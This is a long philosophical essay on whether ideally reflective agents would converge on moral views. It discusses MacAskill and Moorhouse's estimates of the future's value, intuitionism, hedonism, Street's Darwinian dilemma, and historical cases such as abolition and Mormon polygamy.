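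Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are very happy and free, war has ended, nature flourishes and animals hardly suffer. They think even this future could lose most of its potential value. It might be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. Its people might mistreat digital minds or be wrong about what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many such factors, so that one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future.

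A lot depends on whether a future's value is the product of its factors or their average. A future that scores 90% on each of ten factors achieves 90% of the possible value if we average them, which is near-best, but only about 35% if we multiply them, which isn't even mostly great. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, such as the number of lives and how good each one is on average. It makes less sense for others, since having slightly too little art in the world doesn't seem to make everyone's friendships less valuable.

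Moorhouse and MacAskill also define amounts of value using gambles. On their definition, the common-sense utopia falls short of mostly great only if a coin toss between the best feasible future and early extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. Many people would refuse the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the narrow-target view isn't intuitively obvious and has this kind of implication, but they argue that it is surprisingly difficult to find a plausible moral theory that avoids it.

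A critic could answer that people refuse the coin toss because they think it is wrong to risk everything when things are already going so well. If that attitude survives reflection, the common-sense utopia is mostly great for them by this definition. A total utilitarian will say that they have failed to grasp how big the universe is. But whether value keeps growing in proportion to size is one of the free parameters, and it seems unfair to settle it in the utilitarian's favour before asking how much value would be lost because people disagree.

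Some people's values may also require less than others'. If Marta, after reflection, mainly wants people to be safe and free to live by their own ideals, she could be content with a future in which many people live in ways she wouldn't choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with modest aims could get nearly everything they want through trade. For example, people with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a utopia while total utilitarians took the other galaxies.

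Ines and Tomas couldn't make such a bargain, because they want the same galaxies for different purposes. If they divided everything equally, and each thought the other's half almost worthless, each would get about half of what they wanted. If ten groups had disagreements like theirs, each would get about a tenth. Small disagreements between people who want as much as possible can therefore leave them with less of what they want than large disagreements between people who want different things.

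In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in the Forethought essay led him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. This figure is his own judgement, and it isn't the probability that moral views will converge. It also takes account of trade, which both authors find more promising than convergence. On their definition of value, it implies that the future we can expect if we survive is no better than a gamble with a 5–10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90–95% chance of extinction.

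The estimate depends heavily on how narrow the target is. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some undemanding moral view is right, and that on such a view a surviving humanity would achieve 80% of what is possible. If you average across moral views, which some philosophers think is a mistake, this possibility alone adds 16 percentage points (0.2 × 0.8), more than MacAskill's whole estimate. You could then be much more hopeful about the future than he is, even if you expected Ines and Tomas never to agree.

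## What access to the good requires

Suppose a realist is right that deep calm is a better experience than wild joy. This would lead Ines and Tomas to agree only if they could find it out, and it isn't obvious how they could. No instrument measures goodness, and the definition of "good" doesn't settle the question. Philosophers have suggested that people recognise what is good by thinking about it, by feeling it, by studying how human beings flourish, or by growing up among people who already recognise it. These methods are open to different groups of beings, so who we should expect to converge depends on which methods work.

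### Intuition

Parfit thought people recognise normative truths by intuition, and Michael Huemer defends a detailed account of how this works. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer describes an intuition as how something seems to you when you think about it, before you reason your way to a conclusion. Most people have the intuition that enjoyment is better than suffering, and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. Huemer thinks you can reasonably believe that things are as they seem unless you have grounds for doubt. You already follow this rule when you trust your eyes or your memory, and he thinks it would be arbitrary not to apply it to ethics.

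On this account, anyone who understands the ideas involved can have access to the good, including an alien with no human feelings. Self-interest, haste or cultural habits can make something false seem true. Ideal reflection should remove most of these influences, so Huemer and Parfit can expect convergence to extend well beyond human beings.

But after all that reflection, it might still seem to Marta that a doctor must not kill a willing patient, and to Owen that the doctor may. At least one of them would then lack access to the good on this question, and they would have no other way to find out which. Huemer later suggested giving more weight to abstract intuitions, because emotion and culture are less likely to distort them. One such intuition is that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Careful thinkers might well agree about that, but it wouldn't help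 Marta and Owen settle their disagreement.

Carlsmith illustrates a more basic problem in *The despair of normative realism bot*. An imaginary robot wants to make the world as good as possible according to a ranking written inside an envelope, which is buried deep inside Mount Everest. The robot can't reach the envelope, so it treats its own intuitions and desires as evidence about the ranking. It then learns that whatever produced those intuitions had no connection with the envelope. For all the robot knows, the ranking could be anything, and examining its intuitions more carefully won't help.

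Carlsmith thinks Parfit and Enoch face a similar problem, which he calls "very dire", in explaining why people's intuitions should match the moral truths. Enoch accepts that moral facts are a further part of reality, so alien scientists who left out our reasons to prevent pain would have missed something as real as the speed of light. Parfit denied that moral truths require anything extra to exist, either in space and time or outside them. His view avoids adding a further part of reality, but he still has to explain the match.

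### Pleasure and pain

Someone with a bad toothache doesn't seem to need an argument to know that something bad is happening. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu claims that this kind of knowledge is the only moral knowledge people have, apart from what follows from it.

Sinhababu starts from how badly people have gone wrong about morality. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. People have disagreed just as deeply about slavery and genocide. Somebody is mistaken in each of these disputes, so Sinhababu infers that the processes behind most moral beliefs are unreliable. He concludes that we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a process we have independent reason to trust.

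The only such process Sinhababu knows of is introspection, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. He thinks you can notice that your experience is good when you enjoy a meal, just as you can notice that it is bright when you look at a lemon. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. Galileo knew that the telescope worked for distant things on Earth, which gave him reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons. Similarly, introspection is accurate about whether a sound is loud, so Sinhababu trusts it about whether a pleasure is good.

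Any being that can feel pleasure or pain and form beliefs about it then has access to the good. Other feelings can interfere. For example, a man who feels guilty about sex may believe its pleasure is bad. If Sinhababu is right, people who reflected without such interference would agree that pleasure is good and would give up any moral belief that didn't follow from this. Marta would have to stop believing that killing is wrong in itself. Sinhababu admits his conclusion is counterintuitive, but he doesn't think moral intuitions are reliable enough to count against it.

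The weakest step is from an experience that feels good to one that everybody has a reason to promote. Carlsmith objects that if goodness is something beyond pleasure, knowing your own pleasure directly doesn't put you in touch with its goodness. Sinhababu avoids this objection by arguing that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O. But he also accepts that when two things are identical, you can know that one is present without knowing that the other is, as people did when they drank water for thousands of years without knowing it was H2O. So someone could know exactly what pleasure is like and still not recognise it as the thing everyone ought to promote.

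MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar idea in their Forethought essay: goodness may be a property of experiences that we encounter directly, and encountering it makes us more likely to believe that the experience is good. Having an experience would then give us evidence of its goodness, so Ines and Tomas could make progress by each experiencing both calm and joy. Even people who cared only about themselves might end up seeking the same experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit, but that nobody should be confident in it.

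They also point out that the best experiences may be ones that present people can't have. Ines might have to stop being Ines to have the best possible experience, just as a bat would have to stop being a bat to comprehend what it is like to be human. She would then have no evidence from her own experience that it was better than calm. She could ask a being that had it, but if engineers had designed that being to praise its own experiences, its praise would be poor evidence. Even if she believed the being, self-interest wouldn't lead her to bring about an experience that only someone else could enjoy.

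### Facts about flourishing

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd treats goodness like health. A healthy person sleeps well, eats well and has the energy to exercise, and each of these helps sustain the others. Boyd thinks human goods form a similar cluster. People need friendship, cooperation and some control over their own lives, and under the right conditions meeting one of these needs helps meet the rest. He argues that such facts have long influenced what people call good, much as water influenced how people used the word "water" before anyone knew chemistry. On this view, people can be in causal contact with goodness, and gradually learn more about it, without a special moral sense.

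On this view, people gain access to the good by living in different ways and observing what happens. When a country admits women to its universities, people learn things about what women can do and enjoy that philosophers might never have discovered by thinking. People lack access when nobody has tried the alternatives, or when those in power hide the results. Boyd can expect people to converge on what humans need, as doctors have largely converged on what makes humans healthy. Alien anthropologists could learn the same facts but might not care about them.

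If Boyd is right, records of how patients fare where euthanasia is legal are moral evidence. But they wouldn't answer Marta's objection to killing a willing patient unless Boyd could also show her that wrongness depends on flourishing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem by imagining a planet where a different cluster of facts influences what people call "good". On Boyd's account, its inhabitants would mean something else by the word. They would seem to disagree with us about how to live, but we would share no question with them on which our views could converge.

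### A good upbringing

Aristotle thought that lectures on ethics were of little use to people who hadn't already acquired good habits. *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values* (McPherson, 2017) defends a modern version of this idea, drawing on the philosopher John McDowell. McDowell holds that moral demands exist whether or not anyone responds to them, but that people need a decent upbringing to become aware of them. A child who learns when to call something cruel or loyal is also learning to notice cruelty and loyalty. McDowell suggests that "immersion in a tradition might be a respectable mode of access to the real".

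McDowell thinks the tradition people inherit includes a duty to criticise it, so they aren't obliged to believe whatever their parents told them. But they have to criticise it a little at a time. He compares them to sailors who must repair their ship at sea and can't take it all apart at once.

On this account, people have access to the good if they grew up in a moral tradition that is in good order. McPherson expects such traditions to converge on a common morality, including absolute or nearly absolute bans on certain kinds of killing, theft and betrayal. A poor upbringing or a corrupting moral theory can keep people from seeing these demands. McPherson contrasts traditional morality with views that permit physician-assisted suicide, so he would probably side with Marta and say that something went wrong in Owen's moral education. Owen could say the same about Marta's, and a thorough upbringing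 wouldn't show which of them is right, since the people who let creditors sell children had one too.

McPherson therefore needs a way to tell which traditions are in good order other than checking whether they agree with him. He considers using common human needs, but Williams doubted that they settled enough. Every society restrains killing and lying, but the restraints take very different forms, and Aristotle's list of virtues differs from any list we would make now. Williams also thought that members of a traditional society might lose confidence in their moral ideas once they reflected on how easily those ideas could have been different. McPherson follows the philosopher John Cottingham in replying that people have needed safety, affection and loyalty for thousands of years. These lasting needs make some agreement about courage and murder likely, but most people on both sides of the euthanasia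 debate already share that agreement.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Intuition, the study of flourishing and moral education all rely on judgements that people already make. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, we have no good reason to trust those judgements.

Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

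Street thinks the influence is indirect. Our ancestors inherited something like a bird's urge to feed its young, not the judgement that they ought to help their children. Such urges then influenced the judgements people made once they had language and could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about stepchildren would probably be different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument depends only on the broad outline.

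A realist then has to say whether natural selection had anything to do with moral truth. If it didn't, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We could reach the truth only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong. According to Street, we can test a moral judgement only against the facts and other moral judgements. If evolution has distorted all of those judgements, reflection couldn't correct them, even with unlimited time and perfect consistency.

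Realists can instead claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Parfit once suggested that humans might have evolved to respond to reasons as giraffes evolved long necks. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a rival is better. Parents who felt that they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not the feeling matched any moral truth. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require moral truths. It is also clearer, since noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, while it is harder to see how grasping a moral truth would help it survive. And it explains more, including why people tend to favour their own group, which many of us now think is a mistake.

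Street concludes that we should reject realism. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes are a fairly good guide to it. But this kind of access does not guarantee convergence, because reflective creatures that had evolved like lions would have equally good access to their own, different values. Graber (2012) argues in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected* that anti-realists also face a Darwinian dilemma.

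Street's argument also makes agreement among humans weaker evidence that ideal reflection has led them to the truth. If we all inherited the same distorted feelings, careful reflection could lead us all to the same mistake.

### Replies to Street

Some realists defend the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim are flawed and that it is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed.

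Others suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, as skill at astrophysics is. Street replies that astrophysics extends simpler abilities to understand the physical world, which plausibly did help people survive. She thinks an ability to grasp independent moral truths would, like an eye, be too specialised to arise by accident. This assumes that people need a special ability to grasp them, whereas Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think ordinary reason is enough. They argue that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers, so reason better explains why thinkers have come to recommend it. But people might also have arrived at it by extending a sympathy that evolved for family and friends, and Street's argument would apply to that sympathy.

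In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch looks for a third factor that would explain why moral beliefs match moral truths even though neither caused the other. Two clocks can similarly show the same time without affecting each other, because someone set them both. Enoch suggests that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good. Natural selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so if survival is good, their values were roughly right from the start. Reflection could then improve on them.

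Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers roughly the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is true, evolution gave us many true beliefs by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, a realist should admit that our moral beliefs are badly wrong. Either way, he argues, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had.

Enoch's explanation starts from a moral belief that we would hold whether or not it was true. He can reply that every explanation has to assume something, since even biologists who explain why eyesight is reliable have to use their eyes. But creatures that had evolved like lions could say just as confidently that killing a rival's young is good, and that they were lucky that evolution led them to believe it. The third factor therefore shows that a realist's beliefs can fit together, but it doesn't help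 creatures with different evolved values find out who is right, so it gives us little reason to expect them to converge.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard class handout, presents another common reply to Street's argument, which is that the same reasoning would make our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. Many philosophers find that much harder to accept than the same claim about reasons for action. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma because it needs no tracking relation, but that it faces another version of the problem.

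Sinhababu thinks the belief that pleasure is good escapes the dilemma. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings, so natural selection favoured accurate introspection. If our belief that pleasure is good comes from introspection, it is a by-product of a process that evolved to be reliable.

Street had anticipated that realists would appeal to pain. She asks whether minding a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, a species could enjoy pain as we enjoy a massage, and it would be hard to insist that pain was still bad for them. If it is, the badness of pain seems to depend on an attitude, as anti-realists would expect. She mentions patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. Sinhababu answers that Street overlooks the possibility that feeling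 bad is itself a quality of experience. He could say that these patients still have the sensation but it has stopped feeling bad.

This is a good defence of the claim that people know when they feel bad, but a weaker defence of the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent bad feelings. Gibbard's Caligula, for example, knows exactly what his victims feel and wants them to feel it.

### A duty to give away most of your income

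Suppose people with comfortable incomes have a duty to give most of their money away. Nadia earns £80,000 a year. If she reflected for long enough, she would conclude that she ought to give away £50,000 of it.

If internalism is true, reaching this conclusion would give Nadia some motivation to pay, and she may suspect this. A colleague of hers went to a lecture on global poverty and could no longer enjoy his new car, so when the lecturer returns, Nadia finds a reason not to go. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that something like this may explain why people are reluctant to hear about their obligations to charity. Nadia has avoided the question rather than reasoned badly about it. Philosophers can define ideal reflection so that she thinks the question through, but in real life she has to choose to, and she is put off because moral beliefs can motivate her. If enough people avoid such questions,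 their beliefs won't converge, even though each of them could have found the truth.

If externalism is true, Nadia might have less to fear from the lecture. She could follow the argument, sincerely agree that she ought to give away £50,000, and feel no inclination to give anything. Everyone in the audience could share her belief and go on spending as before.

The difference may be hard to observe. An internalist can say that Nadia was a little motivated but wanted a comfortable life more. An externalist can say that she stayed away because she expected to feel guilty. Both can accept MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that motivation is a bigger problem if realism is true, because a morality that doesn't depend on what people want may require things they very much don't want to do.

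### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

Nadia gives £2,000 a year to a shelter for homeless people in her city because she cares about them. She would need the *de dicto* motive, a wish to do whatever is best, to redirect the money after learning that it would do more good elsewhere.

Accurate moral convergence seems to change what people do only if they want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose ten people devote themselves to ten different causes, and then all learn that an eleventh is more important. If they care only about their own causes, they can agree about the eleventh and do nothing for it.

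Smith objected to this motive in *The Moral Problem*. He noticed that when good people change their moral judgements, their motivation reliably changes too. A woman who becomes convinced that she ought to vote for a different party will normally want to do so. An internalist can say that the new judgement motivates her by itself. Smith argued that an externalist has to say she wanted all along to do whatever was right, and now wants to vote differently as a means to that.

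Smith thought this gave good people the wrong motive. They care directly about their children, their friends, honesty and fairness. In Smith's view, someone who cared about these only because it was right to do so would be making a fetish of morality. He compared this to Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if he needs to remind himself that morality permits him to save his wife.

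Externalists such as Hallvard Lillehammer and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a good person can have both kinds of motive. The man can save his wife out of love and also want, in general, to do what is right. The general wish may matter only when his other feelings don't move him to act. If he has come to resent his wife during a long illness but looks after her because he thinks he should, most people would admire him. A wish to do right can also lead someone to a new concern that no longer depends on it. Nadia might start giving to a distant clinic because she thinks it best, and later care about its patients for their own sake.

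Smith's explanation also applies only after someone has changed their mind. If Marta begins to doubt her view of euthanasia, she doesn't yet have a new judgement to motivate her. Concern for her patients might make her look into it, but some of her doubts may be about whether anything besides the patients matters. To take those doubts seriously, she has to care whether she is right. Caring about that doesn't seem fetishistic when someone's life may depend on the answer.

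But the *de dicto* motive can make people worse if their moral beliefs are wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, but helps him anyway. A boy who cared more about doing what he thought was right might have turned Jim in.

### Refusing to follow a wiser self

Even people who could find out what they would think after ideal reflection might not want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection, you would find no justification for putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, and would want to spend the money differently. They ask whether you would still buy the present.

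MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good, whatever it is, confusing or senseless, expect their own views to survive it, or see their reflective self as unpleasantly alien, like Carlsmith's galaxy Joe. They give no survey to support this, but it fits how rarely people behave as if they might be deeply ignorant about morality.

If your reflective self tried to explain its reasons, an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought might not persuade you in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might be able to understand it eventually and still reject your explanation. To act on the conclusion now, he would have to trust you or the person he would become.

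Other people might welcome reflection but exempt certain beliefs from it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Similarly, someone might ask a superintelligent AI to work out the best future for biological humans but forbid it to question whether only biological humans matter. If that belief is mistaken, reflection won't correct it. Two groups that shield opposite beliefs from reflection can't converge on those questions, however carefully they think about everything else.

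Refusing to defer to your wiser self can be reasonable, depending partly on how people gain access to the good. If Huemer is right, a self who has thought for longer with less bias will usually be a better judge than you, and you should be willing to defer. If Sinhababu is right, you should want to know what that self has felt. But if McDowell is right that people see moral demands only from within a tradition, a self who had spent a million years thinking alone might have lost the ability to see some of them. You could then have good reason to buy the present, even though your wiser self would call it a mistake.

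## What past moral agreement and disagreement show

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, so philosophers look for evidence in past moral changes. People once argued about whether slavery was wrong, and now hardly anyone defends it. If argument produced this agreement, more and better argument might also produce agreement on euthanasia.

According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* that moral argument has tended to end in agreement, even on questions that once seemed impossible to settle, such as women's rights and democracy. He inferred that fully rational people would probably come to agree on the questions that seem impossible to settle now. He also thought the best explanation of the past tendency toward agreement was that people had been discovering moral truths that anyone could in principle find by thinking, though they were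 hard to see.

Smith could be right to expect agreement but wrong about its cause, since similar feelings could also have produced it. His evidence also depends on which disputes we count. People have argued about eating animals since antiquity, for example, and still disagree.

### Huemer's liberal trend

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) makes the bolder claim that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberalism. He means a broad outlook rather than a political programme. Liberals in this sense regard people as moral equals, respect individual dignity, and oppose gratuitous violence and coercion.

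Huemer cites changes on many issues. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. Every country has outlawed slavery, most of them within the last two centuries. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Governments once tortured suspected witches and executed people for stealing cabbages. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

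Huemer prefers a single explanation for these changes, which is that liberalism is correct and people have slowly been finding this out. Each change might instead have its own explanation. Perhaps industrial economies had less use for slaves, but we would then need separate explanations for why women got the vote and why governments gave up torture. Huemer thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if unrelated causes had all pushed in the same direction at about the same time.

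Huemer thinks most people absorb their values from their culture rather than work them out for themselves, but at any time a few people are slightly less biased and see slightly further. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once people accepted his view, later reformers could extend it. Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they reason better than their opponents and tend to have more influential jobs.

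Huemer's account explains how a society could move a long way in small steps, but not why the steps should lead towards the truth. Clever and influential people have also led societies into persecution. Huemer has to assume that reformers are right more often than wrong, and his main evidence is the trend itself.

He also compares ethics to science. Ancient Egyptians thought the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but Egyptian astronomers now agree with French ones about how it formed. Hassan replies that scientists usually share a method for settling their disputes, so their agreement is better evidence of truth than agreement in ethics.

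### Other explanations of the trend

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three explanations that don't require moral truth:

- There was one big wave of liberal influence, and it could easily have been a different wave. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian.
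- Liberal values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. The trend might then stop if the economy changed enough, for example if advanced AI left human labour with no economic value.
- Global trade and the fear of war give societies reasons to conform to one another's values.

Huemer could ask why any of these would affect slavery, torture and voting at the same time. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers that the changes are connected, so it is not much of a coincidence that they happened together. For instance, people who learned to organise petitions against slavery can use the same skills to campaign for women's votes. Societies also come to share technologies, economic conditions and lessons from history.

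Hopster adds that people try to be consistent. Someone who respects the interests of everyone in his own tribe, and decides that outsiders are not relevantly different, will conclude that he should respect their interests too. Huemer thinks people need an intuition of moral truth to see that the difference between tribes is irrelevant. An anti-realist can reply that they only need to examine their own values. Someone who respects his neighbours because they can suffer already has a reason to care about outsiders who can suffer.

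In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) argues that the pressure towards liberalism comes from within every society. On his account, early foragers overthrew the males who bullied them, then set up fairly equal societies. Farming brought hierarchy back, but most people dislike being abused for their rulers' benefit and resist when they can. As a society becomes less violent, its members grow less used to violence and empathise more readily with strangers, which makes them more liberal still. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy detects moral truth, but that together they would push unconnected societies in the same direction.

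If Cofnas is right, people might go on agreeing about tyranny and torture without any moral truth to guide them. But ideal reflection could remove one source of that agreement, self-interest, because Firth's ideal observer has no personal stake in anything. Agreement among such observers would have to come from empathy alone, and empathy hasn't settled the dispute between Marta and Owen.

One can also believe in moral progress and reject realism. *Moral Teleology* credits cultural evolution with the origins of modern moral progress and argues that realism can't account for it.

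People may agree after an argument without having been persuaded by it. Hassan cites an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, who asked people to describe the movements of a spot of light in a dark room. Their descriptions were very different at first, but converged when they had to give them in front of a group. Hassan suggests that they were afraid of standing out. People have even more to fear from holding an unpopular moral view, because others may think they are wicked as well as mistaken.

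Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of explanations like these defeats the historical argument for realism. That is too strong, because a possible explanation can still be worse than the realist one. But several of these explanations are plausible, and Smith and Huemer can't show that theirs is the best just by pointing to the trend.

*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that values have changed without converging. Suppose 10% of people in one country, 30% in a second and 50% in a third think that women should be able to hold political office. A century later the figures are 40%, 60% and 80%. All three countries have moved in a liberal direction, but they are as far apart as before. This objection doesn't apply to laws against slavery, which every country now has, but it does mean that a common direction isn't enough to show that people are coming to agree.

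### The Mormon Church and polygamy

For much of the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy on religious grounds, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation that the church should prohibit polygamy, and it did. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who describe the revelation as convenient, use the case to show how outward conformity can eventually change what people believe.

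Mormons and other Americans disagreed deeply about the morality of polygamy before 1890, and that disagreement has now almost disappeared. The government applied pressure first, then the church changed its rule, and later generations grew up with the new rule and came to believe in it. Someone who compared only the views before 1890 with those today could take this for the sort of agreement Smith had in mind.

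Woodruff may have been sincere, and a Mormon today may have excellent arguments against polygamy. But if people could have made the same arguments fifty years earlier, the arguments alone don't explain why the church changed when it did. We would have more reason to think the arguments caused the change if many Mormons had turned against polygamy before the government threatened the church, or if Mormons beyond the government's reach had turned against it at the same time.

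The government could have used the same pressure to spread a bad view, so the fact that Mormons came to share its view of polygamy is little evidence that the view is correct. The pressure doesn't show that the view is wrong either, and the government may have had good moral reasons for opposing polygamy.

### How the United States ended slavery

Both argument and force helped end American slavery. Huemer notes that Abraham Lincoln fought the Civil War to preserve the Union. Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win the war. It raised the morale of Union troops and led some enslaved people to escape from owners in the Confederate states, which weakened the South. Union victory made it possible to enforce the proclamation, and the Thirteenth Amendment later freed the people it hadn't covered.

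Defeat in war best explains why the slaveholders gave up their slaves, whatever they thought of the arguments against slavery. The enslaved people who escaped didn't need a moral argument to want their freedom, which fits Cofnas's point about self-interest.

The soldiers' morale is harder to interpret. If the proclamation encouraged them because they thought slavery was wrong, something had already changed minds in the North, and decades of abolitionist argument may have been part of it. If it encouraged them because they expected it to shorten the war, their morale is weak evidence of their moral views. The end of slavery doesn't show which explanation is right, but letters and diaries from before and after the proclamation could help.

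Huemer accepts this account of the American case but finds it unsatisfying, because every other country abolished slavery too. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if each had its own Lincoln. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many countries abolished slave trading and ownership because Britain pressed them to. If Britain pushed thirty countries into abolition, their laws reflect British power and one change of mind in Britain rather than thirty separate discoveries that slavery is wrong.

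The British change of mind could still support Smith. If British voters and politicians gave up a profitable practice because they had heard good arguments against it, then argument mattered a great deal, even though force spread the result. To find out whether they did, we would need to know who changed their minds, when, and what they stood to lose. Sobel similarly argues, and Hassan agrees, that a historical case for convergence has to show that views converged mainly because of facts, logic and reason rather than force and guile.

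### Judging the past by present values

People who judge the past by their own values tend to find progress, because their values are a product of that past. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is trivially true that values have moved towards modern values.

To see why, suppose a society's values move as the coin-tossing walkers did, one unit a year. A hundred years ago its values were typically about ten units from today's, and twenty-five years ago about five. A historian who scores each year by how close its values were to today's will find that the society has typically been getting better. She would have found the same if the coins had landed differently and her society had ended up with other values.

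This doesn't explain the whole trend. Even someone who hates democracy can see that it has spread, so Huemer is right that there is something to explain. But the historian's values determine whether she counts the change as progress, and Huemer needs it to be progress to claim that people have been discovering the truth.

People with other values would judge the past differently. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become so much smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the US would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A total utilitarian might also object to the growth of imprisonment and factory farming. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that all these examples are open to dispute, but they think such losses are easy to miss, partly because it is often taboo to say that a popular change was for the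 worse.

### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Even if past changes were real progress, whatever caused them may not produce the changes still needed. Workers went on strike, women campaigned for the vote, and colonised peoples fought for independence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't do any of this, though people kill about 200 million of them a day.

Farmed animals therefore provide a test, because they cannot demand better treatment. If moral views improve mainly because victims make such demands, we should expect little improvement for chickens. If people are discovering moral truths by reasoning, and it is wrong to make chickens suffer for cheap meat, people should eventually see that it is wrong.

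People's attitudes toward animals have improved while their treatment of animals has become much worse. Cofnas notes that people in many parts of the world have become more concerned about animal welfare, so a group can gain sympathy without protesting. But factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and according to MacAskill and Moorhouse it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. This looks like a failure of motivation as well as belief, since many people who dislike factory farming still buy its products.

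If farmers stopped keeping chickens in cages, that alone wouldn't show that people had discovered a moral truth. Empathy might explain it, or consumers might have become rich enough to pay more for eggs. It would be stronger evidence if an argument people couldn't answer led them to give up something they valued for the sake of animals they found ugly or frightening.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many important future moral questions to concern beings who can't complain. People who never come into existence can't object, and engineers might design digital minds that enjoy serving us, though creating them could still be wrong. The victims won't campaign on these questions, so anyone who expects moral progress to continue needs a reason to think other causes will be enough to sustain it.

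### Honour and violence in the American South

Philosophers who doubt that moral views would converge can also cite evidence from history and psychology. If some existing moral disagreement doesn't come from ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning, ideal reflection might not remove it.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made this argument in 2008, using research by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans. Fitzpatrick describes the research in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). Nisbett and Cohen believed that many parts of the South had a culture of honour, in which people expect a man to answer an insult with violence. In surveys, white Southerners were significantly more likely than white Northerners to call such violence "extremely justified". They were also more likely to disapprove of a man who didn't respond violently.

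The researchers also tested how employers would treat a fictitious job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike. Without the thief for comparison, Southerners might have seemed more forgiving of criminals in general.

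Doris and Plakias also used a study by Kaiping Peng and others, in which Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, a riot will kill many people. They don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were really responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether a riot would cause suffering.

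### Do these disagreements run deep?

Realists often attribute moral disagreement to different circumstances or factual beliefs. Circumstances may well have mattered in the South. Nisbett and Cohen thought that cultures of honour tend to develop where the law can't protect valuable property such as livestock, because a herder with a reputation for violence loses fewer animals. Such a herder and a Northern farmer might both believe that a man should protect his family, but act differently because only the farmer can rely on a sheriff.

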